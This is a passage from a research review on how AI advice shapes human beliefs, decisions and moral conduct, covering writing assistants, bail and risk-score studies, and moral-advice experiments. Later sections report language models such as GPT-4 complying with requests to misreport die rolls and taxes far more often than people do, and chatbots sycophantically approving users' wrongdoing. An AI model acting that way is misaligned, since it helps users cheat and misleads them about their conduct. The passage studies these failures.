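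In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others after they had written. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who received no warning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. She wonders whether people need to see the warning next to the suggestion as they read it. Without a warning, people had little reason to be on guard. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of users considered the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

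It is still unclear what changed in these people. They may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had just written, or inferred their opinion from their own text, as people without firm views sometimes do. Or the assistant's arguments may have been fresher in their minds than the arguments on the other side. Williams-Ceci mentions all of these possibilities, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them. If the arguments were only fresher in memory, the results would be less worrying, because the effect might fade by the next day.

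### Offloading a belief and trusting a source

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) names and defines what these studies seem to measure. Belief offloading means using something outside oneself, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. It is a kind of cognitive offloading, which also includes saving a password on a computer instead of remembering it. Holding a belief, unlike storing a password, commits people to something, because they act on their beliefs and are answerable for them.

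They set out three conditions for an interaction with an AI system to count:

- **Dependence:** the person holds the belief at least partly because of how the AI presented, combined or recommended it.
- **Commitment:** the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Persistence:** the person's later reasoning and actions stay in line with the AI's output, across time and in different situations.

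Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with an upmarket reputation. He keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see himself as the sort of person who does, although he would have chosen the cheaper Aldi if he had thought about it. If the chatbot had instead compared the shops' prices and quality and left the choice to him, this would have been what they call delegation, in which a person leaves the research to someone else but decides for himself what to believe.

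Guingrich and colleagues are not quite consistent in their definition. They first say that an interaction counts only if it meets all three conditions, but later write that the first two may be enough and that persistence marks when the belief becomes stable. This affects how to classify the experiments. Vicente and Matute's participants depended on the AI and acted on what they had learned, but a few minutes of further errors may not count as persistence. Rickard's three years would, if the model was the cause.

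It is harder to distinguish offloading from ordinary trust in what other people say, which philosophers call testimony. Nearly everyone who believes that the Earth is billions of years old believes it because somebody told them. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a human source passes on her own belief, while an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have reached independently. But a doctor also combines symptoms and test results into a diagnosis her patient could never have reached, and believing her is a standard example of reasonable trust. Chatbots also often repeat claims that users could have found in any encyclopedia. The distinction between delegating and offloading seems more useful, because it depends on what the person does with the answer and applies equally to human advisers.

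Guingrich and colleagues predict, without presenting new data, that one offloaded belief can change others connected to it. For example, someone might accept a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable and then believe what those sources report. None of the experiments above tested this. In the closest result, participants extended the AI's error to evenly mixed tissue samples, which is a much smaller step than changing a connected belief.

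### When it is good to learn from the machine

People learn most of what they know from sources that are usually right, and they would not be more rational if they forgot everything a good adviser had taught them as soon as the adviser left. SickKids considers the change in Rickard's practice beneficial because fewer children had an invasive scan, but it warns that the same process could also make care worse.

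Whether keeping a machine's judgement harms people depends on how accurate their own judgement was. Vicente and Matute's experiments could hardly have found a benefit, because people without the AI already classified about 99 percent of all the samples correctly. The only thing people could learn from the AI was its error, and anyone who adopted its criterion completely would have fallen to its accuracy of about 83 percent. If the task were harder and people alone were right only 70 percent of the time, adopting the same criterion, including its error, would raise their accuracy to 83 percent, and they would keep that improvement after the machine was gone.

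A person who learns to judge as a tool does will tend to be wrong in the same cases, even if the tool is more accurate than she was. Her review will then catch fewer of the tool's errors than her accuracy suggests. A hospital that measured only how well its doctors read scans unaided might record an improvement but miss that they had become less useful as a check on the tool.

Counting correct answers can't show whether a change of opinion is harmful. A person who changes her mind about the death penalty after considering a good argument is no worse off. The objection to the writing assistants is that most users did not realise the suggestions were one-sided, so they had no reason to look for what was missing. Guingrich and colleagues add that millions of people use the same few chatbots, so a change to one model could push many people's beliefs in the same direction at once.

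### How long the changes last

No researcher in these studies retested participants days or weeks after taking the machine away. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but their unaided phases came immediately after the aided ones. The writing experiments also measured only short-term effects. The weeks-long interval in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment came before the exposure, so it makes the measurement of the shift more reliable but doesn't show how long the shift lasted. Rickard's scanning habits changed over three years, but SickKids doesn't describe any period when she worked without further contact with the model, so her case can't show how quickly such a habit fades.

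The missing follow-up matters for claims about elections. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the writing experiments, told Science News that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For a biased writing assistant to do that, the shift in people's views would have to last until they vote, or they would have to keep using the assistant until then. Continued use seems more likely for a tool built into an email program, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated exposure makes the shift larger or whether people get used to the suggestions and stop responding.

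## Does a recommendation change how decision-makers weigh competing goals?

A recommendation can change a person's decision without changing her beliefs about the case, because it can change the consequences she would face for a mistake.

An invented example shows how. A judge must detain or release a defendant, and she puts the probability that he will reoffend at *p*. Let C1 be the cost of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and C2 the cost of releasing someone who reoffends. If she detains him, her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If she releases him, it is *p* × C2. Release is the more costly choice, and she therefore detains him, when

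*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose she considers a harmful release three times as bad as a needless detention, so C1 = 1 and C2 = 3. Her cut-off is 1/4, or 0.25, and she detains a defendant whose risk she puts at 0.30. Now suppose a tool recommends release. It has no information that she lacks, so her estimate of the risk stays at 0.30. But if the defendant reoffends, she can point to the recommendation, which makes a harmful release less bad for her and lowers C2 from 3 to 2. Her cut-off rises to 1/3, or about 0.33, and she releases him.

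In this example, the judge weighs both the harm to other people and the trouble she herself would face. The recommendation reduced only her own trouble, so she hasn't come to care more about liberty or less about crime. Someone who saw only her decisions could not tell whether her values, her worries about blame or her estimate of the risk had changed.

### A default that is costly to leave

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant or ordering a medical test, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or skipping the test. She and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. She wants the same results as the algorithm's designer, but she also wants to avoid an extra penalty that she faces if she goes against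 the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

Let D1 be the extra penalty for a needless detention after advice to release, and D2 the extra penalty for a harmful release after advice to detain. The cut-offs are then

after advice to release: (C1 + D1) / (C1 + D1 + C2)

after advice to detain: C1 / (C1 + C2 + D2)

The judge compares these cut-offs with her estimate of the risk, which already reflects any information in the advice. If D2 is 2 and the other values are unchanged, her cut-off after advice to detain is 1/6, or about 0.17. She would then detain a defendant whose risk she estimates at 0.20, but she would release him if there were no penalty.

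The model predicts that people with such preferences follow recommendations too often. The larger the penalties, the less they use their own knowledge, and if the penalties are large enough, they depart from the advice only when they are certain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people can even make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also sometimes did worse with advice, but that was because they misjudged the evidence, whereas the judge in this model interprets it perfectly. The distortion can be largest in hard cases, where any choice may well be wrong. One possible remedy is to withhold advice in some of those cases.

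The penalty may come from the institution. A doctor whose patient comes to harm has more to explain if she departed from recommended practice, and a manager can more easily defend a bad hire if every assessment was favourable. The penalty may also be psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may measure losses against the result of following the recommendation.

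McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutional penalties to be lopsided, because people can see when a release leads to harm but not when a detention was needless. D1 may therefore be close to zero for judges, in which case a penalty for going against advice would make them harsher after advice to detain but hardly more lenient after advice to release. In the opening example, however, advice to release makes the judge more lenient because following it protects her from blame.

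| Recommendation | Cost to the judge of a harmful release | Cut-off for detention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.25 |
| Release, and she can share the blame | 2 | 0.33 |
| Detain, and she gets extra blame for ignoring it | 5 | 0.17 |

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses Kentucky's 2011 bail law to test the effect of advising judges to release defendants. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the law attached a recommendation to it. From March 2011 to June 2013, court staff used the same checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24. They could tell the judge by phone whether the score meant low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), but didn't give the score itself. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants only.

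A judge who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing more about the defendant from the recommendation, so it should have had no effect if recommendations work only by informing predictions. If they also change the consequences of a mistake for the judge, leniency should have increased for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

In Albright's data on about 131,000 cases, leniency increased in this way. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose from 31 percent by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. Albright excluded offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the citation rule could have changed which defendants came before a judge.

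Albright then compared defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because the judge heard a different label for each group and partly because more of the defendants just above the line had earlier felony convictions. The 6.2-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation. It equals about 40 percent of the lenient bail rate for defendants just above the line, which was 16 percent.

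Before the law, judges could choose whether to consider the risk level, so some may have been reacting afterward to a label they hadn't used before. To account for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining 20 percent, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased leniency near the upper line by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent. An earlier draft (Albright, 2024) put the increase at 50 percent.

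These figures are based on the assumption that judges used the levels equally often at both lines, and on less than three months of data from before the law. However, leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points, and judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low risk.

Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover". McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient choice might now go to the legislature. The study didn't measure blame, though, and other explanations fit the results. Judges had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. They may also have seen the recommendation as legitimate guidance on what bail is for. About 90 percent of cases qualified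 for lenient bail under the new rule, but judges had previously granted it in only 32 percent. To match their existing practice, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. A judge who gave more weight to liberty because of this guidance would have changed her priorities without thinking about her reputation. On the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the finding more broadly, as consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

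A study of judges facing re-election gives some support to the idea that judges fear blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed new crimes changed little. An approaching election gives a judge no information about a defendant's risk, but it makes it more dangerous for her career to release someone against advice who then causes harm.

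Whether it is a mistake to follow a recommendation more often depends on how judges would decide without it. McLaughlin and Spiess mostly assume that the decision-maker would otherwise weigh the two kinds of error as the public would want. But if judges detain too many people because only harmful releases attract attention, sharing the blame with a recommendation could bring their decisions closer to what the public wants. Kentucky's legislature evidently wanted more leniency than judges were showing, but the reform had little effect on incarceration, and Stevenson and Doleac found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

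### Risk scores that recommend nothing

Even without a recommendation, a risk score may draw people's attention to risk and away from other goals. Supporters of such scores usually assume that officials will estimate the risk better and weigh it against everything else as before. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption with 2,140 people from an online platform. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial. The others considered applications for government home-improvement loans, where officials have to weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes.

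Earlier experiments had compared only decisions with and without a score. In one that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. The risk assessment made them more likely to lock up a poor defendant and less likely to lock up a well-off one. The judges may have given more weight to risk or just changed their estimates of how risky each defendant was.

The obvious solution is to ask each participant for both an estimate and a decision. But Green and Chen worried that a question about risk would itself make people think more about risk, whether or not they saw a score. They therefore had about a quarter of participants estimate the risk for 40 people each, while the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Some participants in each group saw the tool's prediction and others did not. For each defendant or applicant, the average estimate from people who saw the score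 stood in for what the decision-makers with the score believed. Green and Chen did the same for people without it. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of refusing = a + b × risk + c × score + d × risk × score

Here "refusing" means detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan, "risk" is the average estimate, and "score" is 1 if participants saw the tool's prediction and 0 if they did not. If seeing the prediction changed only people's estimates of risk, c and d should be zero, because people who perceive the same risk should make the same decisions with or without it. A positive c means people who saw the prediction refuse more often at every level of risk. A positive d means they respond more strongly to increases in risk.

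Participants who saw a score estimated risk more accurately, but they also weighed risk differently in their decisions. In the bail task they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and in the loan task they were more cautious at every level of risk. Green and Chen used simulations to compare these decisions with those they would expect if the score had only improved people's estimates. The change in how participants weighed risk increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent and reduced government lending by 8.3 percent.

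The bail result has another possible explanation. Without a score, people's estimates of the same defendant's risk probably vary a lot, so some participants may detain him and others release him even if they share the same cut-off. If seeing a score brings their estimates closer together, more of them will fall on the same side of the cut-off. Decisions will then follow the average estimate more closely, and participants will look more sensitive to risk even though their priorities haven't changed. This explains the loan result less well, because less variation alone should not make people more cautious at every level of risk. The estimates also came from people who earned a bonus for accuracy, and the decision-makers may have thought about risk less carefully than they did.

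Fear of blame probably doesn't explain the change in the loan task, since participants had no career to protect and the tool suggested no decision. More likely, the score made default seem more important. Participants had read about the competing aims beforehand and had to pass a comprehension test, so explaining those aims once was apparently not enough to keep the score from affecting their priorities. According to Government Technology, they did not seem to realise their thinking had shifted. Officials affected in the same way would have no reason to correct for it.

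Green and Chen's participants were not officials, and each spent only about 19 minutes on the experiment. Green and Chen argue the results may still apply to professionals, because judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same biases as other people. But officials have training, colleagues and rules that may help them keep other goals in mind.

The scores made the loan decisions more cautious, whereas Kentucky's recommendations made bail decisions more lenient. The two findings are compatible because Kentucky's law explicitly favoured release, while the loan score only estimated the chance that something would go wrong. An agency that shows its staff a risk score without a recommendation may therefore still push them towards caution.

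### Who takes the blame?

Reputational cover works only if other people blame a decision-maker less when she follows advice. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests that they may not. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to a failure in an automated system may absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what went wrong, while the organisation that built or bought the system escapes blame. A caseworker who has to use a tool she did not choose could be in this position.

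MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes a study in which participants considered scenarios involving apparently racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. Trust in the AI's accuracy apparently wasn't the reason, since participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas.

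This supports Albright's suggestion that recommendations shield decision-makers from blame, but not the idea that a machine's advice has a special effect. Advice from another person reduced the responsibility observers assigned to the decision-maker by about as much. The study measured what observers thought, which may differ from what a judge or caseworker expects them to think when she decides.

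The result doesn't refute Elish either, because a person can get less blame than if she had acted alone and still get more than her share. The scenarios also concerned decisions that seemed biased, while a crumple zone typically involves someone who failed to prevent a system's error.

People who reject a cautious recommendation may face extra blame, as McLaughlin and Spiess assume. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Office rules can increase this risk. If a supervisor in Allegheny County overrides the high-risk default and the child later comes to harm, her written reasons will be in the file, whereas if she follows the default, she has only followed the protocol, even if the investigation finds nothing.

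If staff expect extra blame for rejecting cautious advice but no protection for following lenient advice, recommendations can make them more cautious but not less. In the opening example, the cut-off would stay at 0.25 after advice to release but fall to 0.17 after advice to detain. A tool equally accurate in both directions would then increase detention, apart from any effect on judges' beliefs.

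### Do guided decisions dull ethical sensitivity?

Some critics worry that people who rely on a tool will gradually stop noticing the ethical side of their decisions. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) uses delivery routes to illustrate how this might begin. A person who plans routes by hand tries to keep them short, but she can't compare every possibility, so the day usually has some slack. An algorithm that minimises distance can remove that slack, and with it the driver's chance to rest. This can happen without anyone deciding that rest is unimportant. Analysts often minimise distance or duration because these are the standard measures, and they seldom consider where the driver wants to stop for lunch.

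Bellenguez and colleagues argue that tools that recommend decisions shift some responsibility from the decision-maker to the analyst. But the analyst has to set general rules before any particular case arises. The decision-maker knows about exceptions and conflicts from experience, and Bellenguez and colleagues compare this knowledge to Aristotle's practical wisdom. She can't pass all of it on to the analyst. Some problems may then go unaddressed because each assumes the other is dealing with them.

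This explains how an important consideration can drop out of a decision, but not whether the planner has become less sensitive to it. She might still object at once if someone pointed out that a driver had no time for lunch. Bellenguez and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and the student experiment in their paper concerns the design of ethically responsible route-planning tools, so it can't show how years of using one affect a person. Green and Chen's experiment comes closer, since it found a change in how people weighed competing goals, but participants could see the score throughout. To test for a lasting loss, researchers could take the tool away from planners who had used it for months, then compare how often they and planners who had always worked by hand noticed that a route left no time for a break.

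Evidence from courts and child protection gives some reason to doubt that professionals easily lose their sensitivity to what a score leaves out. Virginia's judges stayed lenient towards young defendants despite the defendants' high scores, and caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, still complained that the score left out a family's context. But the judges were already lenient before they had the tool. A new judge or caseworker who has always worked with a score may have had less opportunity to learn what it omits.

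## Does machine advice change people's moral judgement and conduct?

Risk scores affect moral decisions indirectly, by changing how much weight an official gives to risk or how much blame she expects. People also ask chatbots moral questions directly, such as whether it was wrong to leave a sister out of a family party. The answer might change what the person judges to be right, what she intends to do, or what she does. One can change without the others. For example, she may decide that she was wrong and intend to apologise, but never do so.

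Her values, such as how much she cares about fairness, honesty or other people's feelings, are more general and last longer than any of these. If a chatbot points out something she had overlooked about the party, she may change her mind about it and still care about fairness as much as before.

### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording of the question. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers kept three of each.

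A week later they ran an online experiment in which each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but object to pushing the stranger.

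Participants who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it in both versions. In the bridge version, the majority took whichever side the advice supported. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser, and it influenced both groups. In the bridge version, the advice may have had slightly less effect when attributed to ChatGPT, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

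Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many may have been right, because the advice may not have changed their judgements. But the judgements participants said they would have made alone suggest that some were mistaken. The advice was assigned at random, so these judgements should have been about the same whichever advice people had read. Instead they differed in the direction of the advice, in most comparisons by as much as the actual judgements did. Only 67 percent of participants, however, thought the others would have judged the same way without advice.

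Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense for studying advice that people have taken in. But these people probably read more carefully than the rest, so the effect on an ordinary reader may be smaller. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice moved people more than the arguments against it.

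When a chatbot gives contradictory answers, it pushes different users in different directions, and the effects would partly cancel out across many users. A more consistent chatbot could have a larger effect on what people think on average, even if it influenced each user no more than before. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on these two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favourable to sacrificing one person for the greater good.

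### Advice to lie about a die roll

People have nothing to gain or lose when they judge a trolley problem. To study conduct, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave people a chance to earn money by lying. They asked 1,817 participants to roll a die in private and report the result. The reward was £0.50 for reporting a one, £1 for a two and so on up to £3 for a six, and one participant in ten received it.

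Most participants first read a short text that encouraged them either to report honestly or to lie. Leib and colleagues had paid other people to write such texts and then trained GPT-J, an open language model, to produce similar ones. They used 20 texts of each kind from each source. The table shows the results for participants who did not know whether a person or a machine had written their advice.

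| Advice | Average report | Share who reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| To be honest, from AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19% |
| To lie, from AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 39% |

Only the participants saw their rolls, so the researchers can't tell who lied. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5, and about 17 percent would have been sixes. Assuming that everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 5 percent of those who rolled another number falsely claimed a six when they had no advice, compared with about 19 percent after AI-written advice to lie.

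The AI's advice worked about as well as human advice, and the difference in reported sixes between the two could easily be due to chance. Participants couldn't tell the two apart, guessing correctly 401 times out of 803. Telling people that a machine had written the advice did not protect them, and those who knew still reported an average of 4.61. This experiment gives no sign that requiring chatbots to identify themselves would make people resist bad advice, though such rules may be worthwhile for other reasons.

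Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, even though people without advice lied enough that it could have reduced lying. One explanation is that people tempted to lie are looking for an excuse, which advice to lie gives them. Following advice to be honest would only mean giving up money.

The participants' later answers partly support this. Among those who knew the source, people who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than people who had read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale). They also thought it was more common (76 versus 67) and more appropriate (34 versus 26). But 34 is well below the middle of the scale, so many of them seem to have still thought lying was wrong. Participants answered these questions after reporting their rolls, so some may have been defending what they had just done.

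### Telling a machine to cheat

People can also get a machine to lie for them. This is delegation rather than advice, but it may make people less honest even when nobody has advised them to cheat.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people take part in a similar task with ten die rolls, each worth between 1 and 6 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three left the reporting to a machine and instructed it in different ways:

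- **Explicit rules:** participants specified which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls. Anyone who wanted to cheat had to state, for example, that a one should become a six.
- **Training examples:** participants chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated and one contained only sixes.
- **A goal:** participants set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

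| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie, so cheating feels less like her own act. This explanation fits the order of the results, but it doesn't fully explain why honesty also fell with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

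The dial may exaggerate the difference, since it has five settings between the two extremes and some participants may not have seen a middle setting as a request to lie. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could. These two experiments also had no human agents. A manager can tell an employee to maximise profit without asking how, so vague instructions may have the same effect whether a person or a machine receives them.

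Later experiments compared human and machine agents. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both kinds of agent. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for at least some cheating, with no significant difference between instructions for people and for machines. In another, participants earned income and told an agent how much of it to declare for a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent and people to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

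Human and machine agents differed far more in how often they complied. When asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent. On the tax task, the rates were 26 and 61 percent. Human agents who refused gave up a bonus for following the instruction. Delegating to a machine can therefore lead to more cheating even if nobody asks for more, because machines comply more often.

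Köbis and colleagues then tested whether warnings would stop the machines from cheating. They tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting in this particular task is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They placed each either in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The ban in the user's message worked best, cutting the odds of cheating by about 99 percent for die rolls and 94 percent for tax reporting. Most of the other warnings helped less, and a reminder about tax reporting had no significant effect when placed in the background instructions.

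This is not very practical, because someone would have to write a separate ban for every task, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models tested, responded best to the warnings. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

The drop in honesty from 95 to about 15 percent is the largest change in conduct in any of these experiments, but it probably doesn't reflect a change in values. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so those who used the dial presumably valued honesty as much as those who reported their own rolls. They behaved differently within minutes because they had a more comfortable way to cheat. After trying both, 74 percent of participants in the later experiments, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

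### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Chatbots seldom urge users to lie for money, but they are more likely to tell users that they did nothing wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects people who ask for advice.

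The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of questions and statements and counted how often the models explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. Their headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, but this figure is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that people approved in 39 percent of the general advice questions, while the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher. On average, the models approved about 87 percent of the time, more than twice as often as people.

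The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. In one case, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human commenter said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. The rate ranged from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen. Some of this may be disagreement with Reddit rather than flattery, because a model that often disagreed with the community in either direction would also side with many of these writers. The third set described harmful acts such as forging a signature, and the models approved of 47 percent of them.

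Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on 7-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares the groups that received flattering advice with those that received critical advice.

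| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10 percent. This may be because people who had lived through a conflict already had a view of it, while those imagining a stranger's dispute had little to go on except the reply.

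Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from a person instead of an AI significantly changed these ratings. Participants trusted replies less when told they came from an AI, but those replies influenced them just as much. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more. The flattering replies may have had their effect partly because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

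These ratings measure intentions, and people don't always do what they intend. The closest measure of conduct was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of participants who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received flattering advice. But an apology in an imagined dispute has no real consequences for the writer, and none of the experiments measured whether participants later made up with a real friend or relative.

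The experiments also had no group without advice, so the difference could have arisen because flattery made people less willing to apologise or because criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Nobody independent judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts to leave room for people to change their minds and to avoid distressing them. In some of these conflicts, the participant may have had nothing to apologise for.

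Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering advice. They rated it 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. This could make the problem hard to fix, because developers who train a model on users' ratings will tend to reward flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

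In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments established a causal effect but questioned the comparison with people. According to the extracts in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent how people talk to each other, since friends flatter too. Meng also warned that a less flattering chatbot might seem less empathetic, which might make people less inclined to use it.

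Cheng and colleagues published a response arguing that no single human comparison is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They had chosen judgements from people with no stake in the dispute, and found similar results with online workers instead of Reddit users. They agreed that close friends might respond differently, but left open whether this would widen or narrow the gap.

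Meng's objection matters more for the first part of the study than for the experiments, because flattery had the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or a machine. The objection is still relevant to how much harm chatbots add. People who ask a chatbot instead of a blunt colleague lose a useful correction, but they may hear much the same thing from a chatbot as they would have from a loyal friend.

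### Passing judgements and lasting values

None of these experiments shows that advice changed anyone's values. Krügel and colleagues measured one judgement just after the advice, and Leib and colleagues measured one report. Cheng and colleagues asked about a single dispute after one reply or conversation. People whose values stayed the same could respond in all these ways if the advice gave them an excuse or drew their attention to one side of the question.

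*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) resembles the longer study that is missing. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would result in 6 million deaths in total, while saving all the soldiers would result in 4 million.

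The cadets first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. Next, the adviser recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. Cadets advised by a robot were about as likely to change their answer after the first recommendation as cadets advised by a human. However, the human group had only 21 cadets, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

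The cadets' reasons changed along with their answers. In the robot group, the share who mentioned keeping total deaths low fell from 49 percent after the first recommendation to 22 percent after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 percent. Most cadets probably cared about both goals throughout, with the advice affecting which they put first at the time. Some may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to see. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, and every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order.

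During the three months, the advisers helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. They gave all their moral advice in one sitting at the end. The study therefore tests whether people accept moral advice from a familiar machine, but not how months of such advice would affect them.

To detect a change of values, researchers would have to randomly assign people to months of advice from a flattering chatbot, a more critical one or none, and test them weeks after the advice ended. The most useful tests would involve conflicts that participants had never discussed with the chatbot. If a woman who asked about a quarrel with her sister becomes less willing to apologise to her sister but not to other people, the chatbot has probably changed her view of that quarrel. The change is more general if she also becomes less willing to apologise to colleagues and neighbours.

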